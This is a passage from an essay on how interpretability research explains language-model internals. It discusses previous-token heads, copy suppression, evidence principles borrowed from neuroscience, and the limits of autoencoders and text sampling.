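Trott tested two of the five on heads that attend to the token just before the current one, using models of four sizes with nine random starts each. In all of them, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve of attention against training time accounted for 95% of the variance across every model and start. The heads' depth varied much more, particularly between model sizes. Larger models developed the heads earlier and more sharply.

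This was nearly the easiest case available, because the models shared a design and training data and the heads do something very simple. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute. The proposal's most practical suggestion is that a finding is a good candidate to recur in other models if it has a function that researchers can define in terms of tokens and that plainly helps predict the next one. Copy suppression meets both conditions, which may be why McDougall and colleagues found it in other models. A circuit for a task that a person invented may meet neither.

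### From an observation to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues, in their proposal of November 2026, address a different gap, between what a method detects and what a researcher may conclude about a mechanism. They offer five principles, and begin with the warning that every conclusion depends on how someone made the measurement. The altered name prompts are a clear case, since the circuit's surprising success came from the ablation procedure. The principles are:

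1. Treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Separate information that is present in the activity from information that the network uses.
3. Separate evidence that a part matters from evidence about what it does.
4. Work out how the parts' roles depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same under new conditions, and then reconsider the unit.

Their example of the fourth principle comes from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a planning area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore it to the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether that side recovered by itself or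 because of the other.

The principles sort existing evidence well. Removing GPT-2's copy-suppressing head shows that the head matters, whereas running the restricted version tests a claim about what the head does. The proposal gives no standard, though, for how much evidence is enough, or for whether 76.9% of one head's effect counts as an explanation. The fifth principle calls for tests under new conditions, but researchers working with ordinary text must still decide which conditions to try.

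### The case that the conditions are missing

Text has no short list of parameters, and each substitute studied so far has a drawback. Choosing a task gives researchers a variable, but adding two short sentences was enough to break the standard description of the name circuit. An autoencoder produces thousands of candidate variables, but another run produces a partly different set. Arithmetic has real variables, but researchers who used them found that the model relied on a large collection of partial rules, because training rewards correct predictions whether or not a single method produces them.

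Knowing how the data were generated may not help either. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe models trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. A researcher looking inside them for gravitational force might have found nothing to match it. Jeffress's reasoning worked for the owl because the owl's circuit does track the variable that the geometry of the problem suggests.

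Serre and Pavlick note that brains gained their abilities under the constraints of evolution and development, whereas developers improve AI models mainly by adding data, computing power and parameters. They give this as a reason why such models may not reveal how brains work. This contrast could also explain why a language model's parts are less neatly divided by function than an owl's, although nobody has measured that difference.

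### What access and sampling can replace

The best reply is that a known variable is less necessary with a language model, because researchers can present any input, record every unit and sample the text itself.

Recording activity alone achieves the least. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded all 4,096 units of Llama 3.1 8B's main stream of activity at 64 points in the network. They recorded only the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which still gives 262,144 numbers per passage. Most units kept similar values from one layer to the next, and activity grew as it passed through the network. When they plotted each unit's value against its rate of change across layers, the path circled about 11 times on average. Any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls will tend to circle on such a plot, so we may learn little about computation from the circling.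 None of these patterns shows what the model computes about a passage.

No one can collect a fair sample of everything a barn owl hears, so biologists judge an explanation mainly by how well it works for the sounds they choose to play. They would struggle to state how much of any cell's ordinary activity an explanation covers. For a language model, researchers can score an explanation on millions of tokens of the kind of text the model was trained on. The 76.9% figure for copy suppression is one such score. Researchers can also pull out the passages where the explanation fails and study those next.

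The owl experimenters needed to know the right variable in advance to choose a few experiments from a vast number. With a language model, a researcher can guess a variable, test it on a huge sample within hours and replace it if it does badly. Autoencoders can supply the guesses, and their instability matters less if each guess is tested this way. Such testing could partly replace the conditions that helped with the owl, at least for components whose function researchers can state precisely enough to build a restricted version.

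Two difficulties with the sample remain. One is deciding which text is ordinary for a model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite research that found autoencoders were more stable when trained on text the model had written, because some outside text was unfamiliar to the model. In tests by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, between 41 and 74% of an autoencoder's features had no match in an autoencoder trained on a different collection of text. People's requests to a chatbot also differ from the web pages and books in its early training.

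The other difficulty is that some patterns are rare. Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 500 million tokens, a typical amount. A pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens would have only about a 39% chance of appearing in that sample, and an autoencoder that mostly finds common features would be unlikely to learn a feature for it. A description could also score very well on average while failing on every such pattern. Researchers can give the model a rare input as easily as a common one, but they have to write it first, which requires some idea of what to vary.
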